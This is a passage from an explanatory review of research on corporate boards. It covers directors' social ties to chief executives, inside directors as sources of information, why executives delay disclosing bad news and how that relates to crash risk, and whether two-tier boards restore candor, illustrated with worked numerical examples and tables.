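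From the year before the departure to two years after it, the company's Tobin's q rose by about 10% when the director was connected and by about 1% when the director was not. A gap this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. Most of the improvement came at companies with weak shareholder rights, but the difference between those companies and the rest was not statistically reliable.

This is the best evidence that ties reduce value on average, but it is not conclusive. Companies do not always enforce retirement ages, so a connected director might stay through a bad period and leave when the company recovers. Some of the improvement came before the year of the departure, which Fracassi and Tate think could be because some directors had already stepped back due to illness. Deaths are a cleaner test, but only 17 of the directors who died had ties, and the similar pattern among them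 could be due to chance. A 10% rise in value is also a large effect for the loss of one director, though Fracassi and Tate calculate that one bad acquisition could reduce value by roughly that much.

Schmidt relied on timing instead, counting only directors who had served for at least three years, on the assumption that a company could not have chosen them with a particular deal in mind. Companies that make many acquisitions can plan for them when they choose directors, so Schmidt expected ties to matter less at those companies. Where advice was valuable, ties were associated with returns about 4 points higher at companies that made one acquisition in the period and, as expected, with no difference at companies that made three or more. But where monitoring was needed, ties were still associated with returns 2.4 points lower at the frequent acquirers, so these companies had not simply chosen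 boards that suited their deals.

Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, studied companies that had to make their boards more independent after rules changed. The companies' chief executives became more closely connected to their fellow executives, except where their social ties to independent directors increased. Chief executives who lose allies on the board may therefore look for them among their fellow executives. The closer ties among executives were associated with better operating performance at companies that outsiders found hard to learn about.

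### What else a tie may carry

Even if ties cause these results, candor may not be the reason. Schmidt takes from Adams and Ferreira's model the assumption that a chief executive reveals private information only to friendly directors, but the data do not record what anyone told the board. Social ties could also produce the results in at least three other ways.

People who belong to the same clubs and charities tend to know many other executives, bankers and investors. *Board Networks and Corporate Innovation* reports that companies with well-connected boards innovate more, especially if they need more advice. The study uses directors' deaths and retirements and a change in listing rules to isolate the effect. Because it covers connections in general, it shows that a company can gain from its directors' contacts whether or not those directors are friends of the chief executive. Some of the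 patents that Kang and colleagues attribute to friendly boards may instead come from such contacts.

Fracassi and Tate suggest that connected directors may sincerely agree with the chief executive and so not look for alternatives. *The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) offers the same explanation for its finding that companies with friendly boards face a higher risk of a sudden fall in share price. As in Adams and Ferreira's model, the same board can have better communication and make more biased decisions.

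Charities account for most of the ties in Schmidt's data, and companies can give money to charities. Kang and colleagues cite press reports that Enron gave $1.6 million to a cancer centre whose president sat on its board as an independent director. Such a gift might make a director hesitate to vote against the chief executive, even if the two are not close friends and the chief executive shares no secrets.

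Studying directors' friendships with senior executives other than the chief executive is one way to separate the effects of information from those of loyalty. *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study in which boards with such ties were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. The ties were most valuable where information asymmetry was high. A director who is friends with the food company's head of sales, for example, may hear about the snack maker's largest customer without owing the chief executive any loyalty.

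## Inside directors as a second source of information

The head of sales, who might confide in a friend on the board, could also sit on the board. So could the finance director, who knows how much of the forecast cost savings is guesswork. The outside directors could then question several people who know the business, and a chief executive who kept quiet about the snack maker's largest customer could be contradicted in the same meeting.

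However, as Adams and Ferreira assumed, these executives hesitate to act against the chief executive because their careers depend on that person. Even those who speak up may avoid the outside directors. Sherron Watkins, the best-known whistle-blower at Enron, took her concerns to its chief executive, Ken Lay.

### Rivals for the top job

Outside directors can reward an inside director for candor because they help choose the next chief executive. Raheja (2005), in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, builds this into a model in which the board monitors projects and decides on the succession. Insiders know more than outsiders about which projects are good, and an insider who reveals a bad one has a better chance of the top job.

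A simplified example with invented numbers shows why rivalry matters. Suppose buying the snack maker would hurt shareholders but be worth $1 million to each inside director, who would help run a larger company. The chief executive is about to retire. The job is worth $6 million to the successor, and each inside director is equally likely to get it. An inside director who warns the outside directors gets the job if they act on the warning, and is dismissed with nothing if they do not.

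| Inside directors competing for the job | Value of silence to each | Chance of action needed to make a warning worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.0m | Never worthwhile |
| 2 | $4.0m | 67% |
| 3 | $3.0m | 50% |
| 4 | $2.5m | 42% |

A sole heir apparent expects to become CEO anyway and has no reason to warn outsiders about a bad project. Each additional rival makes silence less valuable. But insiders also vote, and if there are too many of them, the outsiders may be unable to stop the project, which makes a warning pointless. Shareholders can add outsiders, but larger groups of outsiders find it harder to coordinate. In Raheja's model, the best board balances insiders' incentive to reveal what they know against outsiders' ability to reject bad projects and the difficulty of coordinating them. A company whose managers and shareholders disagree strongly may therefore need a larger board and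 still perform worse than similar companies.

The mechanism needs executives willing to inform on their boss, and that seems rare. Whistle-blowers suffer more often than they gain. A rival for the CEO's job may also exaggerate, so the outside directors need some way to check what they hear.

### When insiders should control the board

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, a draft of an article published in 2008, treat the insiders as a single group with the same bias, and no insider informs on another. They study whether insiders or outsiders should control the board. The group in control can make a decision or delegate it to the other group, and the two groups communicate by cheap talk.

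Suppose the food company must decide how much to invest in its snack plant. The best amount is the sum of two parts. The insiders know the first part, which depends on the company's own factories and could be anything from zero to $60 million. The outsiders can work out the second part only if they study the question. It depends on outside conditions such as the cost of borrowing and could be anything up to $24 million. The insiders always want to invest $5 million more than the best amount. Shareholders lose the square of the error, measured in millions of dollars.

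Outsiders who control the board but have not studied the question leave the decision to the insiders. The insiders' bias causes a loss of 25, but ignoring what they know would cause a loss of up to 300. No one knows what the outsiders could have learned, which adds 48, for a total loss of 73.

Outsiders who have studied the question, by contrast, hand over the decision only if their own part is at least $14 million, because the insiders' preference for a large plant then does less harm. Otherwise they decide for themselves. Insiders who want a larger plant then credibly reveal only whether their part is above or below $20 million, and the loss is 100. The average loss across both cases is 72, so the outsiders gain almost nothing from their study.

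If the insiders control the board, they nearly always decide for themselves after hearing the outsiders' advice, and the average loss falls to 60. The table shows the results of Harris and Raviv's formulas for this example and one with a larger bias.

| Insiders' bias | Have the outsiders studied the question? | Loss with outsiders in control | Loss with insiders in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | No | 73 | 73 |
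| $5m | Yes | 72 | 60 |
| $20m | No | 348 | 448 |
| $20m | Yes | 300 | 448 |

With the larger bias, the insiders reveal nothing, but letting them decide is still worse than having the outsiders decide without their information. Insider control is therefore better when the insiders' information matters much more than the outsiders' and outweighs the harm from the insiders' bias. Harris and Raviv expect this at start-ups, especially in high technology.

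Insider control can also make outsiders work harder. With the smaller bias, studying by the outsiders reduces the loss by 13 under insider control but by less than 1 under outsider control, because outsiders in control keep too many decisions. Shareholders could fix this without giving up control of the board if the outsiders could bind themselves to leave plant investments to the insiders. The loss would then be 62, nearly as low as under insider control, and the outsiders would still set the chief executive's pay.

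Each outsider also has less reason to try as their number grows, because in the model all of them benefit if any one works out the answer. In an example that uses invented values in the type of cost function Harris and Raviv suggest, a single outsider succeeds 69% of the time. With four, each succeeds only 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 76%. With twelve, these figures fall to 11% and 74%.

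Harris and Raviv use this to question the evidence that large boards harm companies. If the outsiders' knowledge becomes more important, a company they control should appoint more of them, but its profits still fall because some of that knowledge is never used in the decision. Large boards and low profits then appear together even though neither causes the other.

### Insiders with a career elsewhere

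The models do not specify which insiders will speak. In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011), Masulis and Mobbs looked for insiders who depend less on their chief executive. They call an inside director "certified" if he or she is also an independent director of an unconnected company. They excluded seats at affiliated companies, such as suppliers and customers, because those seats may reflect a business relationship more than the director's reputation.

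Executives risk less by speaking candidly if they have career options outside the company. In the succession example, an executive with one rival speaks only if the chance that the outsiders will act is above 67%. If that executive could move to another job worth $2 million after being dismissed, the threshold would fall to 50%. Executives who sit on another company's board are more likely to get such offers, because other companies can judge them. They also have a reputation to protect, since they can lose the outside seat if their own company does poorly. Certified insiders are plausible replacements for the chief executive, which puts pressure on the current one. Masulis and Mobbs cite Mobbs's finding that certified insiders are more likely than other insiders to become chief executive.

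The data cover 2,137 companies from 1997 to 2006. The sample excludes financial firms and utilities. It also excludes companies whose chief executive was 64 or older, because they may put an executive on the board simply to prepare a successor. About one inside director in ten was certified. Certified insiders were more common at large companies and those that spend heavily on research, where outsiders most need help. Other insiders were more common where the chief executive had served for a long time or owned many shares, which suggests that some were on the board as the chief executive's allies.

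Masulis and Mobbs compared companies that had a certified insider with companies that had only other inside directors:

- **Performance.** Yearly operating cash flow was higher by 1.32% of assets, or about $72 million for the average company with inside directors. The ratio of market value to book value was 8.8% higher.
- **Acquisitions.** One more certified insider on the board went with an announcement return about 1.6 percentage points higher on completed deals, in a comparison that also included companies without inside directors. Boards with certified insiders were also more likely to abandon a bid that investors disliked.
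- **Reporting.** These companies were less likely to overstate their earnings, and their misstatements were smaller.
- **Cash.** They held more cash.

The result on cash is the hardest to interpret. Masulis and Mobbs argue that a well-informed board can safely let managers keep a reserve, while a weakly monitored chief executive would soon spend it. But Schmidt counted unusually large cash holdings as a sign that a company needs more monitoring.

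A more serious doubt is whether an outside board seat frees executives to speak or is only a sign of their ability. Companies invite successful managers onto their boards, and a company with successful managers will tend to do well whatever they tell its directors. Masulis and Mobbs tested this using share prices. When an inside director joined an unconnected company's board, the home company's shares rose by an average of 0.84% relative to the market over three days. The shares had not moved significantly when the same executives had earlier joined their own companies' boards. But investors may have learned about these managers' talent from the outside invitation.

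An earlier draft, Masulis and Mobbs (2008), found that companies were already performing better before their insiders gained outside seats, which favours talent as the explanation. The final version matched 91 of these companies with similar ones and found no reliable difference in operating performance beforehand. Afterwards, the ratio of market to book value rose by about 7% at the companies whose insider gained an outside seat and fell by about 8% at the others. The gains from insiders with outside seats were also larger at companies that spend heavily on research. This fits the idea that these insiders pass on information, but able managers may also matter more at such companies, and none of the tests records what insiders told the board.

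### When the chief executive is the only insider

Most large American companies no longer have this second source on their boards. Gordon (2007) found in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* that the share of independent directors on large companies' boards rose from about 20% in 1950 to about 75% in 2005. Almost half of the companies in Masulis and Mobbs's data still had an inside director besides the chief executive. In Spencer Stuart's 2025 figures, the chief executive was the only insider on at least 65% of S&P 500 boards.

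Shareholders' losses depended on which insiders left. After the reforms of 2002 and 2003, the proportion of companies with ordinary inside directors fell significantly, while the proportion with certified ones hardly changed. Companies seem to have kept the insiders they valued most. Over the whole period, shares fell by 1.1% on average when a certified insider's departure became public, and by 1.5% for departures after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The departure of other insiders had no significant effect on share prices. This evidence suggests that many companies lost little by removing executives from the board, but a minority lost something valuable.

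An experiment also suggests that having only one insider may do little harm. In *Board structures around the world*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello had university students play directors. The insiders knew whether a project was good and gained whenever the board accepted it, good or bad. The outsiders did not know, and gained only from accepting good projects. In theory, a board with a single insider should reject everything, because the outsiders know that the insider would support any project. Boards with several insiders and a one-vote majority of outsiders chose what was best for the firm in 93% of sessions, and the outcome changed little when there was only one insider.

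The experiment leaves out most of what determines whether a second insider is useful in a company. All the insiders had the same information, so a second one could not add a fact that the first had left out. Nobody could promote or dismiss them, so they did not have to compete with rivals or worry about a boss.

Masulis and Mobbs cite work by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira that found more volatile performance at companies where the chief executive was the only insider on the board. Masulis and Mobbs take this as a sign that such a chief executive has more power over decisions. The finding suggests that a board can have a larger share of independent directors and a more dominant chief executive at the same time. It does not show that shareholders were worse off, because volatile results include very good years as well as very bad ones.

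The 2003 rules did not require companies to go this far, since a board of ten could include the chief executive and three other executives and still comply.

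## Withholding bad news under career pressure

When the chief executive is the only insider on a board, the other directors depend on that person to report failures as well as plans. Suppose the food company bought the snack maker last year, and the chief executive has just learned that the snack maker's largest customer is leaving. If the directors heard this now, they could sell the business or cut its costs before the losses grew, but they could also conclude that the chief executive should never have bought it.

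### Why executives wait

The chief executive may hope that the customer will change its mind or the sales team will find another, so that nobody need ever know. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, mostly finance chiefs. Some said they delayed bad news in the hope that the company's position would improve before the next required report. Others preferred to release it quickly and build a reputation for openness. More than three-quarters of those surveyed would give up some economic value to keep reported earnings smooth.

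Executives also fear for their reputation. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2016), a manager who learns privately how a project is going may keep it alive because ending it would mean admitting failure. For example, a bank manager may renew a loan that the borrower cannot repay. In that setting, where a default reveals a bad project, the distortion tends to be worse when people expected the project to do well.

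Pay can add to the temptation, because an executive who will soon be free to sell a block of shares loses money if bad news comes out first. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* cites evidence that share-based pay can lead managers to withhold bad news for this reason. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur found that even highly able managers were slow to report bad news, so a delay is not a reliable sign of a weak executive.

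### How small delays end in a crash

Stock price crash risk is the likelihood of sudden large falls in a company's share price. As Tan (2025), in *Skin in the Game*, notes, a growing body of research links crashes to weak governance, and especially to bad news that companies disclosed too late. Much of that research builds on a model by Jin and Myers (2006), in *R² Around the World*, which works as follows:

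1. Executives see some news about the firm that investors cannot. Investors can insist only on results that match what they know.
2. When the hidden news is good, executives keep the extra money for themselves, for instance as perks.
3. When it is bad, they give up some of that money to cover the shortfall, and investors see the results they expected.
4. If the bad news continues, covering it eventually costs the executives more than their position is worth to them. They stop, and investors learn everything at once.

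Suppose, with invented numbers, that the food company is worth $10 billion and suffers a setback in each of four quarters. Each setback permanently lowers profit by $7.5 million a quarter and would cut the share price by 3% if investors knew. The executives are willing to give up at most $25 million a quarter in bonuses, perks and comfortable budgets.

| Quarter | Shortfall to cover | Price fall if executives report each setback | Price fall if they hide setbacks |
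|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.5m | 3% | None |
| 2 | $15.0m | 3% | None |
| 3 | $22.5m | 3% | None |
| 4 | $30.0m | 3% | 12% |

Good news in the third quarter could have reduced the shortfall, and investors might never have heard about the first two setbacks. An executive who valued the job more would have covered a larger gap, so the crash would have come later and been bigger. The total loss is the same in both columns only because the example leaves out what the directors could have done about the problem in the first quarter.

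Jin and Myers compared 40 stock markets from 1990 to 2001 and found more crashes in countries where companies were less open. A crash is only an indirect sign of secrecy, though, because a drug developer's shares can collapse on the day a trial fails even if its executives are as surprised as everyone else. The timing of a release may also depend on events outside the company. *Peter DeMarzo* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012) describes research in which executives report good news quickly but hold bad news until a lot of other bad economic news arrives.

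### Reading delay from share prices

Researchers cannot see the bad news that executives withhold, so they look for indirect evidence of it. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how share prices reacted to good and bad announcements, such as dividend changes and earnings forecasts. Suppose one piece of news raises a company's value by 6% and another lowers it by 6%. If executives leak most of the good news early, the price may rise only 2% on the day of the announcement. If they withhold the bad news until they have to release it, the price falls the full 6%.

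Kothari and colleagues found that investors react more strongly to bad news than to good news, as this reasoning predicts, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. But the stronger reaction can also occur without delay. In a model by Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), managers with a long-term stake in the firm disclose only very good and very bad news, and investors still react more strongly to the bad news.

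In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and colleagues tried to detect the hidden news itself using short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold because they expect the price to fall. The part of short interest that ordinary factors do not explain may reflect bad news that managers know but have not announced. The results also suggest that managers generally withhold bad news, though less where the risk of a lawsuit is high and more where they have stronger reasons to support the share price. The method assumes that short sellers and managers tend to know the same things.

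### Executives who have less to fear from dismissal

In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped American companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. Studies of later years found that chief executives no longer seemed to delay bad news. This was odd, because the rule did not address their fear of dismissal. In *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, an article from the University of Georgia's Terry College of Business, the accounting researcher John Campbell describes a chief executive's position under the rule: "I can still delay bad news. I just don't tell anyone."

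The rule may have stopped good news from leaking early. The price would then rise by the full 6% on the day of a good announcement, and the gap between the two reactions would close even if executives hid bad news for as long as before.

In *Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?* (2018), Campbell, Stephen Baginski and two colleagues found that executives with more reason to worry about their careers delayed bad news more, and that severance pay agreed in advance reduced the delay. Terry College's *The softer side of severance pay* adds that severance made more difference to younger executives, who have shorter track records and more working years ahead. *Ex Ante Severance Pay, Managerial Exit Costs, and Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure* found that severance did less to prevent withholding when executives had more to lose by leaving.

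This is the most direct evidence that executives' fear of losing their jobs causes some of the delay, and it fits Ferreira and Li's model, in which severance makes executives more willing to admit they need help. But an executive with enough standing to negotiate severance may also have less to fear from bad news.

### Why shareholders may want less information

If openness puts executives at risk, they will want something in return. Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance*, a draft of an article that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2012, build a model around this price. A firm's owners first decide how precise its reports will be and then hire a chief executive, whose ability nobody knows, including the executive. Later a report gives a noisy indication, s, of that ability. Measured against an average executive, the owners' new estimate is

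s × q/(q + τ),

where q is the precision of the report and τ (tau) is the precision of what the owners believed beforehand. The more precise the report, the more weight they give it. They then keep or replace the executive.

Suppose that chief executives' contributions to the food company vary with a standard deviation of $10 million, and that replacing one costs $5 million. The owners therefore dismiss anyone they estimate to be more than $5 million below average. Executives foresee this and ask for enough extra pay to cover their expected loss from dismissal. The table applies the model to two cases, in which a dismissed executive loses $5 million or $8 million.

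| Weight on the report | Chance of dismissal | Owners' gain from better decisions | Extra pay if dismissal costs the executive $5m | Extra pay if it costs $8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | 13% | $0.3m | $0.7m | $1.1m |
| 50% | 24% | $1.0m | $1.2m | $1.9m |
| 80% | 29% | $1.6m | $1.4m | $2.3m |
| 100% | 31% | $2.0m | $1.5m | $2.5m |

The owners do best with perfect information when the loss is $5 million, since it brings them $2.0 million for $1.5 million of extra pay, but with no information when the loss is $8 million. In both cases a vague report is worse than no report, because it leads to enough dismissals to raise executives' pay without improving the owners' decisions much. In another version of the model, where the owners use the information to expand or shrink the firm, an intermediate level of precision can be best.

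If the owners had to pay a dismissed executive $8 million in severance, they would dismiss only those who seemed more than $13 million below average. Perfect information would then be worth about $0.5 million to them instead of costing them that much. Hermalin and Weisbach prove more generally that, in this version, the most precise information is best if the severance equals the executive's loss. They doubt that owners would pay that much, because the executive would then be paid more for doing worse.

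Higher pay is not the only drawback of better information. The executive can also distort the report, for example by booking orders early in return for secret rebates. In the model, the owners expect this and correct for it, so they are never fooled. The executive has to distort the report anyway, because the owners would mark down an honest one as well. More precise reports make the problem worse, since each extra dollar of apparent profit then improves the executive's reputation more.

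Penalties for distortion help only if they are severe. An executive who expects a mild penalty still distorts the figures and asks for more pay to cover the risk of getting caught. In Hermalin and Weisbach's example, the pay needed to compensate the executive for distorting the figures rises until the penalty reaches half the level that would stop distortion. At that point, this pay is about 41% higher than with no penalty.

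The model predicts that laws requiring more disclosure will raise executives' pay and make them lose their jobs more often. Hermalin and Weisbach cite research on German banks, where executives became easier to dismiss and their pay rose after an 1884 reform increased reporting requirements. They acknowledge that newer data are needed. In a 2011 summary of the article, they add that shareholders may lobby for stricter disclosure once they have hired an executive, although they would have been better off committing in advance not to. Shareholders in Adams and Ferreira's model have the same commitment problem with monitoring.

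### What news for investors says about news for directors

The studies of delay observe what executives tell investors, not what they tell the board. They describe disclosure to directors only under certain conditions.

A delay in disclosing bad news to investors is evidence that the chief executive withheld it from the board only if directors learn the news no earlier than investors do. If the food company's chief executive tells the board at once that the customer is leaving, and the directors agree to say nothing while the sales team tries to win the customer back, a researcher would record a delay even though the chief executive had been candid with the board.

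The executive must also have similar reasons to hide news from investors and directors. Investors can sell their shares or sue, while directors can dismiss the executive. An executive who worries mainly about the share price may confide in directors who want to protect it too. One who worries about dismissal has more reason to mislead the board. Because false public statements carry legal penalties, an executive could be more honest in public than in the boardroom.

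Finally, a change that makes executives more open with investors need not make them more open with directors. Armstrong and colleagues found greater transparency after the independence reforms, but this does not settle whether directors heard more or less in private.

These conditions seem most likely to hold where the board has no sources of its own. Hermalin and Weisbach refer to several publicised cases in which executives withheld so much from directors that their only information came from the company's public documents. They also note that their model covers a board and its chief executive if the report goes to the directors. The evidence on severance applies better to boards than the evidence on share prices, because it concerns the fear of dismissal, and in most companies the board makes that decision.

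### Friendly boards and crash risk

If executives are more candid with friendly boards, directors should be able to deal with problems early, and crashes should be rarer. *The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* instead found higher crash risk at companies with friendly boards. The study attributes this to groupthink, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that friendly boards let executives keep withholding bad news.

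Evidence on stricter boards supports the same conclusion. Lawrence, Nguyen and Wick, in *Stock crash risk and the independent board leadership structure*, found lower crash risk at companies with an independent chair, especially where the need for monitoring was high. These companies corrected their published accounts less often and were more likely to replace the chief executive after a crash. However, well-run companies may be more likely to choose an independent chair.

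How much the first result counts against the friendly board argument depends on what makes a board friendly. Researchers often measure friendliness by social ties. *The Relation between CEO-Friendly Boards and the Value of Cash Holdings*, for example, classes a board as friendly if at least one independent director has a social tie to the chief executive. But an executive with bad news has to trust the whole board. One friend among ten directors may argue for leniency, but the chief executive still has to admit the failure to the other nine. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, noting that Schmidt found social ties with only about 4% of board members.

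The researchers measured board friendliness by how closely the chief executive's politics matched the independent directors'. They scored each person from −1 to 1 by subtracting donations to Democrats from donations to Republicans and dividing by the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, a chief executive who gave only to Republicans would have a similarity of 0.5 with a board whose directors' scores averaged zero. Average similarity at the American companies they studied rose from 0.72 in 2000 to 0.85 in 2019.

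Their argument is about when an executive will admit that a project is failing. The table uses invented numbers to show the executive's chance of keeping the job. A strict board keeps 10% of executives who admit a failure, and a friendly one keeps 80%. If the executive says nothing, the project recovers by itself 40% of the time. If it does not recover, the loss becomes visible, and the executive keeps the job 10% of the time where outside shareholders are strong and 90% of the time where they are weak.

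| Outside shareholders | Admit failure to a strict board | Admit failure to a friendly board | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 80% | 46% |
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 94% |

The executive discloses bad news to the board only if the board is friendly and outside shareholders are strong enough to make withholding it risky. When shareholders are weak, the executive does not disclose it even to a friendly board, because the executive's job is safe either way.

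Across 26,228 yearly observations, companies whose chief executives and directors had similar politics had a lower crash risk, measured by how far a share's largest moves, after removing those of the market, tended to be falls. The effect was small, with crash risk lower by about 2.3% of a standard deviation for each one-standard-deviation increase in similarity. Consistent with the argument, the link was statistically reliable only at companies with many institutional shareholders or few rules protecting managers.

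Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe what executives told their boards, but three other findings are consistent with executives being more candid. Companies with similar boards were more likely to sell acquisitions that investors had disliked from the start. They also wrote down their assets by more when the share price suggested that the accounts overstated their value. Large share purchases by their independent directors earned returns closer to those on the chief executive's purchases, though the difference was reliable over only two of four periods. Adams and colleagues used the same kind of evidence in their study of committee work.

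To test whether similarity itself lowered crash risk, the researchers used purchases of local television stations by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster. Directors who lived in the affected areas gave more to Republicans afterwards, while chief executives' donations did not change reliably. Crash risk was still lower where the purchases predicted greater similarity. But the purchases raised a director's score by only 0.023, which can change similarity by at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The purchases may also have changed how local news covered companies, which could affect crashes directly.

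The two findings on friendly boards can both be true. A friend on the board may protect an executive from the consequences of withholding bad news, while a board that shares the executive's outlook may make it safer to disclose it. Dasgupta and colleagues also found some of that protection at companies with weak outside shareholders, where chief executives who shared their board's politics were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results and their companies had a lower Tobin's q. Neither effect was reliable at companies with strong outside shareholders, so even where the friendly board seems to have heard more bad news, the company was not measurably worth more.

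## Whether separating advice from monitoring restores candor

In these theories, chief executives withhold information because the directors who advise them can also overrule or dismiss them. A company could separate advice from monitoring with a two-tier structure, in which a management board runs the firm and a supervisory board monitors it. A chief executive can then take a problem to one group without alerting the other. Adams and Ferreira extended their model to this case and classified the board structures of 40 countries, using data mostly from 1998 to 2003. Twenty had unitary boards, 16 (including Germany and China) had two-tier boards, and four (including France) had both.

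### What the executive tells each board

Suppose the food company has two boards. The management board consists of senior colleagues with manufacturing experience, who advise the chief executive on how much snack production to contract out but cannot take over the decision. The supervisory board can take it over but gives no advice. As before, the chief executive knows which kind of snack the plants can handle, and with probability c nobody on the supervisory board does.

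The chief executive tells the management board everything, because this improves the advice and carries no risk. A unitary board also gives advice in return for information, so the chief executive in the original example shares information with even a fully independent board until the private benefits of control, b, exceed 4.25. A supervisory board offers nothing in return. By Adams and Ferreira's formula, the same executive volunteers information to it only if b is no greater than about 0.016, so almost any taste for power is enough to keep it uninformed.

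Shareholders lose no candor by making the supervisory board fully independent, because the executive would not talk to it anyway. Adams and Ferreira's warning about rules that require more independence therefore applies only to unitary boards.

The drawback is that the monitors often cannot act. A supervisory board that does not know which kind of snack is relevant could only guess that half the production should go to other firms, with an expected loss of 0.0833. A well-advised chief executive loses shareholders only 0.0184, so the directors leave the decision alone. If c is 0.5, they can intervene usefully only half the time.

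### When two boards are better than one

Shareholders get good advice from both a friendly unitary board and a two-tier structure, so the choice depends on which monitors more. The friendly board always has the information but is only as independent as the chief executive will tolerate, a level labeled I′ in the original model. The supervisory board is fully independent but has the information only with probability 1 − c. The two-tier structure is therefore better when I′ is below 1 − c.

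The table uses the original example, with g = 0.05 and c = 0.5. It measures monitoring against an ideal board that is fully independent and always informed, which would take control 1.8% of the time.

| Private benefits, b | Independence of the best unitary board | Its monitoring, as a share of the ideal | Monitoring with two boards | Better for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 50% | Unitary |
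| 5 | 0.85 | 85% | 50% | Unitary |
| 8.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 10 | 0.42 | 42% | 50% | Two-tier |
| 20 | 0.21 | 21% | 50% | Two-tier |

The switch comes at

b = σ² + (1/12 − σ²) / (σ²(1 − c)),

which is about 8.5 here. It depends heavily on c. If supervisory directors usually learn what they need by themselves (c = 0.2), shareholders prefer two boards once b passes 5.3. If they rarely do (c = 0.8), b has to pass 21, because a monitor who knows nothing is of little use however independent it is.

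The choice between one board and two hardly matters to shareholders in this example. Even at b = 20, their expected loss is only 0.5% smaller with two boards, because monitoring has little effect on the outcome. In the earlier variant, where monitoring costs the board a twentieth as much, two boards become better for shareholders once b exceeds about 0.44, and at b = 1 they reduce the expected loss by 11%.

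Having two boards also lets shareholders choose each board for its own job. Adams and Ferreira prove that the best management board shares all the chief executive's preferences, while the best supervisory board shares the shareholders' preferences. Shareholders then get the exact advice a like-minded board gives, without letting the same directors set the chief executive's pay.

All this assumes that the management board has the expertise the chief executive needs and that the supervisory board has none, which is doubtful. A footnote in Adams and Ferreira's 2003 draft quotes a survey by the search firm Korn/Ferry suggesting that a supervisory board may bring "greater breadth of expertise". At the food company, the director who used to run a supermarket chain would sit on the supervisory board. The chief executive could get that director's opinion of the snack maker only by telling one of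 the monitors about the deal.

### If the adviser passes information on

Adams and Ferreira also explicitly assume that the management board never tells the supervisory board what it hears from the chief executive. They add that two boards that communicated perfectly would not really differ from a unitary board.

It may be hard to keep what is said on one board from reaching the other. In Raheja's model of inside directors, rivals for the top job gain by informing on the chief executive. If the supervisory board chooses the next chief executive, the finance director has the same reason to tell it that the snack maker may lose its largest customer. The chief executive therefore has reason not to confide in an ambitious colleague.

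A small addition to the model shows what a leak would do. Suppose there is a fixed chance that the supervisory board learns whatever the management board knows. The chief executive then faces the same trade-off as with a unitary board, except that the cost of disclosure shrinks in proportion to the chance of a leak. The highest independence at which the executive still confides in the management board becomes I′ divided by that chance. With b = 10 and c = 0.5, the results are:

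| Chance of a leak | Highest independence that keeps the executive talking | Chance that the monitors are informed | Monitoring, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.71 | 80% | 57% |
| 80% | 0.53 | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 0.42 | 100% | 42% |

Shareholders benefit from a moderate chance that what the executive tells the advisers will leak to the monitors, because the executive still finds the advice worth the risk and the monitors learn more than they would from their own sources. Once that chance passes about 42%, shareholders have to make the supervisory board friendlier to keep the executive talking, and at 100% the result is the same as with the friendly unitary board.

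Shareholders would be unwise to aim for the best probability of a leak, because they cannot measure it and the chief executive may overestimate it. If the supervisory board is fully independent and the executive believes the probability is 50%, the executive stops confiding in the management board as well. The expected loss then rises from 0.018 to 0.052, an increase far larger than any gain from a leak. The benefit of two boards therefore depends on whether the executive trusts the separation, and a single leak could destroy that trust.

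### Companies that can choose

French companies have been free to choose between unitary and two-tier boards since 1966. Rouyer explains in a study of these companies that unitary boards are not made up of insiders, since the law allows at most five executive directors and limits employees to a third of the seats.

Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards*, found that companies with severe information asymmetry tended to have unitary boards, while those where insiders had more opportunity to extract private benefits tended to have two-tier boards. Both results fit the model, in which a high c favours one board and a high b favours two. The second result fits less closely, because an opportunity to take value out of a company is not the same as an executive's taste for control.

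Belot and colleagues also found that the chief executive's job depended more on performance at companies with two-tier boards, and they take this as a sign of stronger monitoring. In the model, however, unitary boards should be the stricter ones among companies with the same c, because shareholders keep a unitary board only where it monitors at least as much as a supervisory board would. The finding fits the model only if companies with unitary boards have a higher c, so that they keep a friendly board because a supervisory board would learn too little. The result on information asymmetry suggests that these companies do have a higher c.

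An earlier version of the research, *Lessons from The French Exception*, reports that companies that financial markets and institutions already monitored well were less likely to have two-tier boards. This suggests that outside monitoring may let a company's single board concentrate on advice. Takeovers are one source of such monitoring, and Adams and Ferreira point out that they are a pure form of it, since a raider gives the chief executive no advice.

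The French evidence covers which structure companies choose and how often they replace chief executives, but not what executives told either board. Executives may also influence the choice of structure. In their 2003 draft, Adams and Ferreira consider a board that monitors to decide whether to dismiss the manager. They warn that a powerful manager may then want two boards, because the supervisory board knows less and so may be less likely to dismiss. They therefore doubt that letting companies switch is always better than requiring one structure, although they favour a choice when shareholders control it. They also note that few managers lose their jobs in Germany and Austria, which have two-tier boards. The French comparison is better evidence because it covers companies under one country's laws, and it suggests that supervisory boards act on poor results.

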